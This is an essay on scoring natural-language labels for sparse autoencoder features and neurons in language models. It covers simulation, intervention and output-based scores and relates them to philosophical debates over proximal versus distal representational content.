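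*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reported some early success classifying images with an SAE built for a text model. But *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) examined models that place images and text in one shared space and found that most SAE features in effect responded to only one of the two. Some image features and text features consistently responded to related inputs, so pairs of features connected pictures to words. For such a pair, "pictures of bridges" and "text about bridges" would be better labels than "bridges".

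*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports that building more structure into the visual side of an SAE made its features more consistent across images and text. A feature that responds to both may therefore reflect the SAE's training as well as the model.

### Many routes to one cause

Philosophers have also argued for distal content from the fact that one thing can appear in many ways. In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske conceded that there is no principled way to choose between proximal and distal content for an organism with only one way to detect something, such as the bacteria with internal magnets. He then considered an organism with at least two ways to detect the same thing.

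In Garson's version of the argument, an object F produces two proximal stimuli, such as an image on the retina and a sound in the ear, and either is enough to cause an internal state R. R can't be about one stimulus in particular, since the other causes it just as well. The only choice that doesn't seem arbitrary is that R is about F.

Schulte's solution relies on perceptual constancy, which lets an animal track a fixed property of an object while the input to its senses varies. Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* quotes Schulte's example of a toad looking at an elongated object 1 cm high. The object's image on the retina spans 2 degrees when the object is far away and 32 degrees when it is close, but the toad's T5(2) cells respond both times. An object of the right kind is present in all the normal cases, but no single retinal pattern is.

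Garson sees constancy as a special case of Dretske's idea, since the standard examples each involve a single sense, and he thinks Schulte gives no reason for this restriction. Schulte (2022) rejects the criticism in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*. The Golden Gate Bridge feature resembles the cases that both proposals describe. It responds to differently worded text, much as the toad responds to images of different sizes. It also responds to pictures, which are more like a second sense.

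Balthazar points out that Schulte's argument requires the input to have varied while natural selection was shaping the visual system. If the toad's ancestors had only ever met one retinal pattern, that pattern would have been as constant a cause as the object, even if their visual system could have handled others. Similarly, if the training text always referred to a village by the same name, the many-routes argument would give no reason to prefer the village to the name.

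The thing a label names must also exist if it is to be the remote cause of the activations. A feature might respond to "Sherlock Holmes", "the detective of Baker Street", the Russian spelling of his name and drawings of a man in a deerstalker hat. "References to Sherlock Holmes" would outscore a short list of strings for the same reason as in the Eiffel Tower example, but Holmes never existed, so he can't be the remote cause. A high score for a label that names a thing therefore doesn't by itself show that the thing caused the activations.

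### The list of all the routes

The standard objection to the many-routes argument is that all the routes together form another proximal candidate for R's content. If R occurs whenever there is a certain image or a certain sound, R could be about "the image or the sound". Dretske raised this problem himself. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, bacteria that had light sensors as well as magnetic ones might represent "local magnetic north or reduced light" instead of low-oxygen sediment.

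Dretske answered that some animals can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. Garson illustrates this with a kangaroo rat that can see and hear rattlesnakes and may later learn to recognise their smell. Because the rat can always add another sign, no fixed list of signs can be what its internal state represents over time. Loewer objected in 1987 that learning ends at death, after which the list is complete. Dretske later dropped learning as a requirement for having content, and kept it only for content that explains behaviour.

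Loewer's objection applies even more easily to a language model, because its weights stop changing when training ends. The model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so the list of inputs on which a feature fires is finite, though extremely long.

New routes to activation can still appear within a passage. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature that fires on the names of functions that perform addition. It fires on "bar" when the code defines "bar" as a function that adds, but not when "bar" multiplies. So even an arbitrary name can activate the feature if the code defines it as addition. This is the closest thing in their paper to Dretske's open-ended learning, but the definition is also text, so the full list of inputs already includes it.

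Schulte deals with the list differently, by holding that a perceptual state represents the most natural, meaning the least disjunctive, of its normal causes. Garson finds this plausible but ad hoc, because Schulte adds the condition to get the right answer instead of deriving it from a deeper principle.

Limiting the length of labels has a similar effect, since it excludes the list of strings and leaves "references to the Eiffel Tower". Besides being convenient, the short label continued to work on new text where the list failed, and that difference depends on what the feature responds to.

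Whether a label is sufficient also depends on who reads it. "References to the Eiffel Tower" is enough for a scorer that already has information about the tower's names, nicknames and location. A scorer without that information would need a list, even though the feature would be the same. *VASAE* (2026), which describes a method for naming SAE features, calls feature naming "a preliminary indexing tool". It makes sense for an index to use words that readers already know, but their knowledge can't determine what the feature represents.

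Using length to answer the objection has a more basic problem. "Text that refers to the Eiffel Tower" covers every string on the list in seven words. Similarly, "a retinal image of the kind worms produce" covers the many possible images in the toad's case. Each phrase picks out proximal things by mentioning the distal one. A length limit can therefore rule out the full list, but it can't settle whether the right label is the tower or text about the tower.

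### Test items that would separate the labels

Test passages could separate the candidates by describing the same thing in different words, using the same words for different things, or keeping the text the same while the facts change. Here are the predictions from three labels, assuming that the scorer knows the facts when it applies the third:

| Test item | "The words Eiffel Tower" | "References to the Eiffel Tower in Paris" | "The Eiffel Tower in Paris is closed" |
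|---|---|---|---|
| "The iron tower on the Champ de Mars was packed." | silent | fires | silent |
| "We had dinner at the Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas." | fires | silent | silent |
| "The Eiffel Tower is closed today", posted when it was closed | fires | fires | fires |
| The same message, posted when it was open | fires | fires | silent |

The wording and subject-matter labels make opposite predictions on the first two items. On a test containing only such items, their accuracies would add up to 100%, so even a modest difference between them would be clear.

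*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) comes close to testing whether a feature still fires when the same thing is said in different words. For each feature, a language model is given 15 passages on which the feature fires and writes ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate it. The paper shows that features that look easy to interpret can still have low sensitivity.

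This measures the feature instead of a label, and the new passages may reuse wording from the examples. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, possibly because the labels left out something important in the examples. A test of labels would need to instruct the model to keep the subject of the examples but avoid their words.

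PS-Eval, a benchmark from *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025), presents a word such as "space", "save" or "ball" in two contexts where its meaning differs, and checks whether the most active SAE features also differ. The paper interprets those features by the next words they promote. For "save", those words relate to saving money in one context and to "Cache" in the other.

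The results for "ball" are less clear. The paper treats "park" as a sign that the feature represents a formal dance, but the word could just as well be the second half of "ballpark". PS-Eval tests whether SAEs separate meanings. It doesn't score labels, but researchers could use its context pairs to compare wording labels with subject-matter labels.

*SAGE* (2025) uses similar items while writing a label. Its explainer proposes hypotheses about a feature and tests them on short sentences written for the purpose. The examples in the explainer's prompt include negative controls such as "She left for Paris" and a sentence that tests "last" as a verb, "Batteries last for hours." These tests give the explainer evidence against a bad label before anyone scores it.

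Changing only the facts can't produce evidence of this kind, because the message about the tower produces the same activation whether the tower is open or closed. Facts can influence a model's weights through its training text, but the weights are the same for every test item.

A scorer given only the text can't respond to the change either. So any world label gets the same score as a matching subject-matter label, such as "text from which a reader would conclude that the Eiffel Tower is closed", as long as the scorer applies both in the same way.

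Giving the scorer the facts makes the world label do worse. Suppose that every report that the tower is closed appears twice in the test, once when it is true and once when it is false. The world label then predicts firing for only half of the reports that the matching label covers, and that half is unrelated to the activations. If the matching label has a balanced accuracy of 1.00, the world label scores 0.75.

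In ordinary text, a strict world label can sometimes outscore a broad subject-matter label. The label "rain is falling" did so for a feature that mostly did not activate on false reports. However, a more careful subject-matter label can mention the signs in the text that the feature responds to.

The limit also applies to models that accept images. A photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and a computer-generated image with the same pixels produce the same activations, even though only one was made by photographing the bridge.

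## Scoring a label by the feature's effects on output

A label about the world and a matching label about text can lead a scorer to predict the same activations, and then no choice of test passages will separate them. But later layers of the model use a feature's activation, and changing it can change the next token. Several groups have therefore graded labels by how well they describe a feature's effect on the output. If, as some philosophical theories hold, a state's content depends on how the rest of the system uses it, these tests might be better evidence of content than activation prediction.

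### Replacing real activations with predicted ones

Bills and colleagues tried a score of this kind alongside simulation scoring. The simulator predicts a neuron's activations from the label as before. The researchers then run the model again with the predicted activations in place of the real ones and measure how much its next-token probabilities change. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula for this ablation score:

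ablation score = 1 − E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))]

Here m(x) is the model's next-token probabilities at each position in a text x, s(x) is the list of predicted activations for neuron n, and μ is the neuron's average activation over all tokens. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. AvgJSD averages it over positions, and E averages over texts. If replacing the neuron's activations with μ causes a divergence of 0.020 and replacing them with the predictions causes 0.015, the score is 1 − 0.015/0.020, or 0.25. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than μ.

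The test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable stand-in. The agreement isn't very surprising, because both scores compare the same predictions with the same activations. But a wrong prediction barely lowers the ablation score if the neuron hardly affects the output at that token, whereas the correlation doesn't depend on the neuron's effect on the output.

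As in simulation scoring, labels that produce the same predictions get the same score. OpenAI's announcement of Bills and colleagues' work gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences. If two neurons each did one of these jobs, the label "full stops" could score 1 for both. Bills and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not describe such downstream effects.

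### Swapping a neuron's activation between prompts

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that high-scoring labels often wrongly predict when neurons fire. Because a model can encode information that it never uses, the paper also tests whether the model uses a neuron in the way its label suggests.

Suppose a neuron has the label "years". The experimenter runs the model on "The year after 2000 is" and records the neuron's activation. The model then processes "The year after 2023 is", with the recorded value in place of the neuron's own. If the model relies on this neuron for the year, it should now answer 2001. If it answers 2024, the neuron doesn't control the year in this task. Huang and colleagues call the swap an interchange intervention, and write the condition for passing as

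τ(M run on b, with a set to z) = τ(M run on s)

where M is the model, a is the neuron, b is the prompt that receives the swap, s is the prompt that supplies the value z, and τ picks out the relevant part of the output. The condition has to hold for every pair of prompts. One successful task would be strong evidence for a label, while each failure only weakens it, since the neuron might matter in some other task.

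The task about years is only an illustration. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues used concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together covered about 80,000 of the GPT-2 XL labels, or 27%. Each concept had two tasks, and one of those for locations was to complete "The capital of Canada is". They checked that the model could do each task correctly without any swap, then tested 256 pairs of prompts.

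Huang and colleagues chose which neurons to swap in three ways: by how well the labels fitted the concept, by how selectively the neurons fired on the relevant words in the test prompts, and at random. On most tasks, neurons chosen by label changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Neurons labelled as about numbers changed it more often than random ones, but far less often than neurons chosen by how selectively they fired. In no task did swapping a single neuron change the model's behaviour in the expected way.

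This counts against the labels more than against the idea that a neuron's firing pattern shows what the model uses it for. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that fired most selectively on the relevant words accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Firing was therefore informative about use, but GPT-4's labels left that information out. The comparison favours selection by firing, though, because that method used activations from the test prompts themselves. And if hundreds of neurons carry a concept together, as Huang and colleagues think likely, swapping one of them may have no effect even when its label is right.

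In the capital-city task, the condition compares the model's answer after the swap with its own answer to the other prompt. A model that had learned a false list of capitals could therefore satisfy the condition just as well. The fact that Ottawa is the capital of Canada matters only when the experimenters choose prompts that the model answers correctly.

### The reputation feature

Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9b that is hard to describe by its inputs but easy to describe by its effects. Amplifying it makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The feature fires where such words are likely to come next, for example after the invented phrase "The scandal badly damaged the firm's", and these passages may have no other wording or subject in common. Its input-based label scored only 0.6 on detection, not far above guessing. To predict its activations, a scorer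 would have to work out which words were coming, much as the model does.

To grade labels for such "output features", Paulo and colleagues compare text that the model generates with and without an intervention on the feature. The intervention score is

S = E[log p(z | i) − log p(z | g)]

where z is the label, i is text generated with the intervention, g is text generated without it, and p is the probability that a second language model assigns to the label after reading the text. If a label has a probability of 0.001 after ordinary text and 0.02 after text with the feature amplified, the difference is log 20, or about 3. The score is the average of such differences over many prompts.

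The strength of the intervention has to stay fixed, because a strong enough intervention makes the model repeat the same few words, and that output is easy to label. Paulo and colleagues measured strength by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (another measure of distance between distributions) from the model's ordinary next-token probabilities to its altered ones. They adjusted the intervention on each feature until this divergence was within about 10% of a target.

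Paulo and colleagues took 40 passages of 64 tokens on which the feature fires, cut each one off at the first firing, and let the model continue for up to eight tokens. They gave ten passages to the explainer and used the other 30 for the scoring test. The explainer saw which tokens became more probable under the intervention and wrote a short label such as "numbers". As controls, they repeated the test with randomly initialised SAE features and with labels shuffled among the features. Both controls had clearly different score distributions from the real features and labels.

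Each feature had two labels, one written from activating passages and scored by fuzzing, the other written from the feature's effects on output and scored by intervention. In layer 32 the two scores had a slight negative correlation, meaning that features that were harder to label from their inputs were, on average, slightly easier to label from their outputs. This does not show that labels which predict activations well tend to describe effects badly, because the two scores belong to different labels. There was little correlation in the early layers, where intervention scores were low throughout, or in layer 41.

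The score may also favour labels that use the same words as the output, because language models tend to give a higher probability to words that have already appeared in their input. If the amplified feature makes the model write "reputation", the label "reputation" may score higher than "public standing", although both describe the effect. Paulo and colleagues did not test rewordings of the same label, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

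### Labels written from outputs

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) graded the same labels on both inputs and outputs, which Paulo and colleagues had not done. It compared labels written from activating passages with labels from two methods that use only a feature's effects on output.

One method, VocabProj, requires a single matrix multiplication. It applies the model's final step, which turns activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary, directly to the feature's direction v:

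w = W · LayerNorm(v)

W is the matrix for that final step, and LayerNorm is the rescaling before it. The explainer receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens in w. The other method, TokenChange, holds the feature at a high activation on 32 short random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

For the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", and did the same for two other features chosen at random. GPT-4o mini then had to pick the set of texts that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table gives the percentage of labels that passed:

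| Evidence for the label | Gemma 2 2B features, input | Gemma 2 2B features, output | Llama 3.1 8B features, input | Llama 3.1 8B features, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 56.6 | 49.2 | 30.3 | 71.8 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 | 56.5 | 18.2 | 64.2 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 | 54.9 | 21.4 | 72.0 |
| All three together | 66.6 | 64.9 | 36.0 | 71.2 |

These are SAE features from the residual stream, the main set of activations that each layer reads and adds to. For Gemma, labels written from inputs did better on the input test and labels written from outputs did better on the output test, as one would expect when the test resembles the evidence used to write the label. The Llama features are an exception, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe this pattern as holding across all their models. Llama labels written from activating passages did as well on the output test as TokenChange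 labels and better than VocabProj labels. It seems that for some features, a description of the inputs also describes the effects well.

The most direct comparison for selecting labels by activation prediction uses neurons in an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The research group Transluce had written several labels for each neuron and kept the one with the best simulation score. These labels passed the input test 89.8% of the time, against 85.6% for ordinary labels from activating passages. They passed the output test 39.0% of the time, against 36.9%, with a margin of error of 1.9 points on each figure. Transluce's process differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Still, it gives little sign that choosing labels for how well they predict activations made them describe the neurons' effects on output more accurately.

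Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input and VocabProj labels for 100 Gemma features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features, described different aspects that made sense together for 23%, and had no clear relation for 13%. For the other 23%, the output label was more general. One feature fires mainly on text about business competition and promotes words about war, which together suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label that mentioned only business would omit the feature's effect on the output.

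Output-based labels can also describe features for which no activating passages are available. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features recorded as never firing and wrote prompts from the tokens those features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those in another part of the network. Most of the successful prompts were a start marker followed by one token, which shows that the features can fire but not that they respond to any recognisable subject.

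Both output methods give the explainer only a list of tokens, without the sentences or situations in which they might appear. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that the methods can describe only what the model's vocabulary can express, and may work poorly for features that track a token's position in the text. The choice of test also matters. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), who propose the FADE framework for checking how well descriptions fit features, observe that the field has no standardised evaluation methods. For example, an intervention score of 3 and a pass rate of 65% have no common scale.

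### Content and the needs of the consumer

Ruth Millikan's "Biosemantics" (1989) sets out the best-known account on which a representation's content depends on its use. She distinguishes the mechanism that produces a representation from the consumer, the mechanism that responds to it. The consumer's function is roughly the effect for which natural selection preserved it. The representation's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to perform that function in the normal way.

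One of her examples is the beaver that slaps the water with its tail. Other beavers take cover when they hear the splash. Taking cover helps them only if there is danger, so the splash means danger rather than the sound that reaches their ears. By the same reasoning, the magnets in Dretske's bacteria represent low-oxygen sediment, because the swimming mechanism needs them to pull toward it.

This differs from choosing the content that best predicts the state. If nine splashes in ten were false alarms, the label "danger" would predict the splashes poorly, but on Millikan's theory it would still be the right label, because the genuine alarms explain why beavers respond to splashes.

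Critics think the theory can assign content that is too remote. In "Intentionality and Teleological Error" (1992), Paul Pietroski imagines animals called kimus that acquire a liking for red. Each dawn they climb a hill to see the red sky, which happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley. Selection favoured their response to the inner state because it helped them avoid predators. The theory therefore seems to imply that the state represents a place free of predators, even if no kimu could recognise one, whereas most people would say it represents something red.

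### What effects can separate

If use matters to content, effects on output could decide between labels that tie on inputs. Imagine a test sample in which every passage about rain uses the word "rain" and reports that rain is falling. The labels "the word rain", "text about rain" and "text in which rain is falling" all predict the same activations. But they suggest different things about what should happen when an experimenter amplifies the feature in a prompt that doesn't mention the weather:

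| Prompt | "The word rain" | "Text about rain" | "Text in which rain is falling" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "On her way out she picked up her" | no clear change | "umbrella" | "umbrella" |
| "Is it raining outside? Answer yes or no:" | no clear change | no clear change | "yes" |

These predictions are guesses about how a model would use such a feature. If they were correct, "umbrella" would be evidence against the wording label, and "yes" would suggest that the model uses the feature as a report of the weather and not just as a topic. A feature that makes the model answer as if it were raining has something in common with a belief that it is raining. This similarity is the strongest argument for using effects as evidence of distal content.

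Scoring by effects on output gives "rain is falling" and "text in which rain is falling" the same score, as scoring by activations did, because both labels lead to the same expectations about the model's output. Outputs such as "umbrella" and "yes" are also tokens. A text-only model can act only by adding more text, whereas a person who sees a chair can sit on it. A model continuing a novel should answer "yes" to "Is it raining?" when it is raining in the story, whatever the weather outside.

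The scoring prompts further encourage reading a label as a description of text. In Paulo and colleagues' intervention test, the scorer completes a sentence that begins "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", so it will treat "rain" as something a passage contains. Similarly, in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test, the judge matches labels to sets of texts and has no other evidence.

Labelling a feature by the effect it predicts best would also favour near effects, for the same reason that activation prediction favours near causes. Suppose that amplifying a feature makes the model write "umbrella", and that the feature influences readers only through that word. If the activation has a correlation of 0.8 with the word, and the word has a correlation of 0.1 with readers taking an umbrella, the activation's correlation with the readers' behaviour is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. A label about tokens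 would therefore score much higher than one about readers. There is some sign of the same bias across layers. Paulo and colleagues found higher intervention scores in later layers and suggest that this is because those layers are closer to the output.

In Millikan's theory, a feature's content depends on what has to be true for its effect to be useful, not just on which effect is predicted best. None of these tests measures usefulness. They also push features to artificial levels, so the effects may not be the ones for which training shaped the feature. The interchange test is closer to normal use because it inserts a value that the neuron has on another prompt.

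Applied to a language model, the theory would treat the later layers as the consumer and training as the process that gave them their function. During the main phase of training, a feature helps when it improves the prediction of the next token. An activation of the rain feature is useful if the text continues as texts about rain do, which holds for the novel as well as the diary. All these successes depend on the text still to come, so a use-based theory may give the feature the content "words about rain are coming". Input tests would miss this content, but it is still about text and not about the weather.

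A defender of distal content can reply that people write "Ottawa" after "The capital of Canada is" because Ottawa is the capital, so the fact about Canada helps explain why the prediction succeeds. But although the text and the fact usually agree, training rewards the prediction that matches the text when they don't. If most of the training text had said "Toronto", a model that predicted "Toronto" would have done better. Later training on human feedback could change this if raters checked answers against the facts, since false answers would then be rated lower even when they sounded like ordinary text.

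Researchers could test part of this argument by switching off a feature and measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token in true and invented reports of rain. If predictions worsened equally in both, the feature's usefulness would not depend on whether rain had fallen. A larger drop in accuracy on true reports would be harder to interpret unless researchers had first matched the reports' wording, because true and invented reports also differ in style.

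## Whether choosing a score is choosing a content

Different scores can rank different labels highest for the same feature. For the Gemma feature linked to both business competition and war, the passages that activate it suggest a label about business, while its effects on output suggest one about war. A researcher who chooses one of these labels could mean it as a summary of when the feature fires, an interpretation that suits some purpose, or a claim about what the feature really represents. Whether a preference for proximal content is a fault depends on which of these the researcher means.

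### Labels as summaries

One can avoid the philosophical question by treating a label as only a summary of when a feature fires. The label can then be accurate or inaccurate, but it makes no claim about what the feature represents. Activation prediction is then clearly the right kind of test, because it measures how accurate the summary is. A preference for labels about text wouldn't be a bias either. An activation depends only on the tokens, so a summary of when it occurs should be about tokens.

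Some researchers do work this way. Huang and colleagues explicitly treat a label as a set of strings, and Paulo and colleagues tell their scorer that a label is a feature of text.

On this view, any mismatch between a label and its feature's activations is an error in the label. If a feature labelled "references to coffee" fires on "coffin", the label is wrong, and the firing cannot count as a mistake.

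Many papers claim more than this. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a property of the input that a large enough network would dedicate a neuron to representing. The title of the paper on grammatical features across languages says that language models "share representations" of grammatical concepts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue that explaining a network by its features already treats them as representations, meaning internal parts whose function is to encode information about something outside the system. Their example of strong wording is Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), which describes its project as extracting a model's "internal belief". Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on activations and did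 not score labels, but a summary of when a classifier gives a positive answer is very different from a belief.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts work by Harding to give three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property Z. First, the activations must carry enough information about Z for a classifier to detect it. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task. Third, misrepresentation must be possible, so that copying in activations from an input with Z makes the model more likely to treat an input without Z as if it had Z. A simulation score bears only on the first condition, and testing the other two requires interventions on the model.

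Meeting all three conditions still doesn't settle how distal the content is. Let Z be either "the text reports rain" or "rain is falling where the author is". A rain feature carries some information about both. Removing its information about the text also removes its information about the weather, because the text is its only source for that. Copying the feature's activation into a passage about a dry day could make the model continue as if it were raining, which fits both readings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a representation as corresponding to "features of the input data (and hence the external world)". The "hence" depends on the disputed assumption that a feature which represents something about a passage also represents something about the world.

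### Contents for different purposes

A researcher could instead accept that labels ascribe content but deny that there is a hidden fact about which content is correct. The philosopher Frances Egan develops this position in detail. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she holds that a computational theory describes a system's causal organisation as the computation of a mathematical function. The theory also describes the system's normal environment, including reliable correlations between things in it and the system's internal states. She argues that these descriptions together explain how the system succeeds. On her view, saying that a state represents an edge or a fly adds only a "gloss", an informal characterisation that connects the theory to the ability people wanted to explain.

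Her example is a frog whose internal state correlates with flies, with food and with small dark moving things. Theorists may say the state means "fly" when explaining the frog's place in its environment, "food" when explaining how the state helps the frog survive, and "small dark moving thing" when explaining how the prey-catching mechanism works. They can classify a case as accurate or mistaken only relative to a gloss. If we apply this to a rain feature, its activation on a description of rain in a novel is a mistake under the gloss "rain is falling" but correct under the gloss "text about rain".

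There are still limits on which content we can choose. As Egan explains in *Explaining Representation*, such content depends partly on the environment and partly on the ability being explained, as well as on practical considerations. "References to football" would be a bad gloss for the rain feature whatever anyone wanted it for. But "text about rain" and "rain is falling" both pick out things that correlate with the feature, so the choice between them would depend on the ability in question. Text is enough to explain how a model continues a novel, but we have to mention the weather to explain how an assistant gives good advice about umbrellas.

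*Seeing Past Causes* (Collier, 2018) reaches a similar pluralism without making content depend on the theorist. The toad's T5(2) cells respond to anything with a worm-like shape and movement, including a distasteful red earthworm that toads don't normally eat. According to Collier, the cells have two contents, "wormy" and "prey". "Wormy" explains how the visual circuit turns its input into a response, while "prey" explains the toad's behaviour, because snapping is appropriate only when prey is there. Both are genuine contents because evolution selected the cells for firing when prey is present, by way of firing when something wormy is present.

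Giving a feature one content for how it works (wording) and another for what the model does with it (weather) isn't parallel to Collier's case, where "wormy" and "prey" are both properties of the worm. Collier rejects contents about the light between the worm and the eye, using Dretske's notion of a channel condition, which is a link between a source and a receiver that generates no new relevant information, such as the wire between a petrol tank and its gauge. If text were a channel condition between the weather and the activation, the same reasoning would make the weather the content. Text clearly isn't one, because writers add denials, forecasts and invented storms, so much of the information about rain in a passage originates with the writer. Collier's argument therefore supports having several contents but doesn't justify skipping over the text.

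Daniel Dennett's intentional stance may look like an even better defence of choosing labels by prediction. Someone who takes this stance treats a system as a rational agent and predicts what it will do from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. For Dennett, an ascription of belief is correct when it belongs to an interpretation that predicts the system well. To the objection that a complete physical description would predict even better, he replies that it would miss patterns that the interpretation captures briefly. A short label has the same advantage over a list of ten thousand strings.

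However, we use the intentional stance to predict the behaviour of a whole system, while an activation score tests predictions of one internal state. In an example of Dennett's, a programmer says of a rival chess program that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helps predict the program's moves, but no line of its code states such a rule. Similarly, treating a language model as believing that it is raining in a story might predict its answers well even if no single feature corresponds to that belief. There might also be features with no place in such an interpretation, such as one that counts the steps in a calculation. So Dennett's view gives some support to judging interpretations by a model's behaviour, but very little to judging them by when a feature fires.

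Critics think these views give up too much. Karen Neander calls the position content pragmatism, and *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist* describes its supporters as agreeing with eliminativists that mental content isn't real while continuing to ascribe it. Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, accepts Egan's distinction between mathematical content and content about the environment, but not her view that the second is a mere gloss. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues that content has a real explanatory role in some parts of neuroscience.

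Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, makes the objection that matters most for labels, which is that even if we can't say exactly what the toad's cells represent, it doesn't follow that their content depends on our interests. An aneroid barometer can work as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and where. Which one it is depends on the system it belongs to, not on the interests of the person reading it.

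### A choice that nobody states

On Egan's view, a label is legitimate if it suits the purpose for which someone chose it, but in an automatic pipeline that purpose is often unclear. Paulo and colleagues proposed detection and fuzzing partly because simulation costs several times as much. For the feature that fires on "it" in sentences about the weather, detection kept the label "text about the weather" and one version of fuzzing kept "the word it". If choosing a score were choosing a content, this feature's content would have depended on a computing budget. A pragmatist can accept that content depends on explanatory purposes, but saving money on a test is not an explanatory purpose.

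A default can still be reasonable. A pipeline's purpose might be obvious to everyone who uses it, or its prompts might state it, as they do when they tell the scorer to look for features of text. But someone who finds the label "rain is falling" on a public website, without the prompt, can't tell whether it passed a test of passages, tokens or effects on output. Orlandi reports that Egan compares ascribing content to measuring temperature, where a number locates an object on a scale. A label without its test is like a temperature of "20" with no indication of whether the scale is Celsius or Fahrenheit.

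Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a related point about explanations in general. They cite a saying that one can only interpret a network at a given precision and under a given measure of precision, which they credit to Dmitry Vaintrob and extend at Nora Belrose's suggestion. They regard the choice of measure as a value judgement, since someone who wants to steer a model roughly can tolerate errors that someone who has to guarantee its safety can't. They also warn that researchers who think they have no theoretical commitments easily adopt the wrong ones.

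Their point is about how good an explanation has to be, not what a feature is about. But the two kinds of choice become hard to separate when a single score is used for both. Recording the test, the passages and the intended reading beside each label would take very little work, and would let a pragmatist check whether the label suits a new purpose. It wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks that content is a matter of fact.

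### Scores as evidence about content

If there is a fact about what a feature represents, a score can only be evidence of it. Artiga and Sebastián have strong reasons for doubting that statistical dependence alone could be that fact. The theories they criticise grew out of scientific practice. Neuroscientists often take an early visual cell to represent the stimulus most likely to make it respond strongly, and pipelines do something similar when they show an explainer a feature's strongest passages. Usher's theory makes this precise. For a state R to represent S, two conditions have to hold:

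P(R | S) > P(R | S′) for every other candidate S′

P(S | R) > P(S | R′) for every other state R′

The first condition requires S to be the candidate that makes R most likely, and the second requires R to be the state that makes S most likely.

Artiga and Sebastián test this on a predator that avoids honeybees and also, by mistake, harmless drone flies that look like them. Suppose each kind of insect triggers the predator's alarm state 60% of the time. If 40% of the insects it meets are bees and the rest are drone flies, most of its alarms are false. The state still seems to mean "bee", since otherwise it would be hard to explain why the predator leaves harmless food alone. On a theory that uses these proportions, killing some bees could change what an animal's state represents.

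The same thing happens with labels when the test passages change. Suppose a feature fires on every true report of rain and on 40% of the false ones. If a large test set contains 100 rain reports and 90 are true, "rain is falling" scores about 0.98 when applied by someone who knows the weather, and "text about rain" scores 0.97. If only ten are true, the scores are 0.47 and 0.68, so "text about rain" now scores higher even though the model is the same.

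Anyone who takes the highest-scoring label to be what the feature represents is using simulation scoring as a theory of content, although nobody proposed it as one. The criticism applies to that use of the score.

One part of the objection doesn't carry over to models trained on text, because philosophers mostly agree about how distal the content of perception is but have no agreed answer for these models. A pipeline that returns "text about rain" might therefore be right. But it would tend to return the nearer content whether or not that was correct, so its output is weak evidence of how distal the content is.

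The theories also fail to explain why a state represents anything at all, since almost everything carries information about its causes. Scores have the same problem, because features of models with random weights can score nearly as well as features of trained models. Pragmatists have it too. Wu (2026) points out in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that even if content is an interpretation, something must make a system eligible to be interpreted that way.

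Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a standard of correctness that doesn't mention content. They define an explanation as faithful to a model to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies match the model's own at every layer, so matching the outputs isn't enough. Simulation scoring applies a similar test to one feature at a time, so a high score is a small step toward faithfulness. But the labels "rain is falling" and "text that reports falling rain" can imply the same activations, and would then be equally faithful. There is a fact about whether an explanation is faithful, but it is a fact about how the model computes.

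### The function that training gives a feature

Artiga and Sebastián suggest that function could supplement statistics in determining content. A state may correlate best with something nearby and still have the function of representing something further away. Neander's theory also appeals to function, and it adds a principle for choosing between links in a causal chain. Garson explains that this principle relies on an asymmetry, since on Neander's account an effect carries information about its cause but never the reverse. The worm causes the worm-shaped image, so the image carries information about the worm. When a mechanism has the function of responding to both, the content is therefore the worm.

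Schulte objects that the principle can let perception represent hidden properties, which Neander wants to exclude. If an insect turned red whenever it ate potassium, and toads evolved to catch red insects because they needed potassium, then on this principle the toad's state would represent potassium. Collier also finds the principle somewhat ad hoc.

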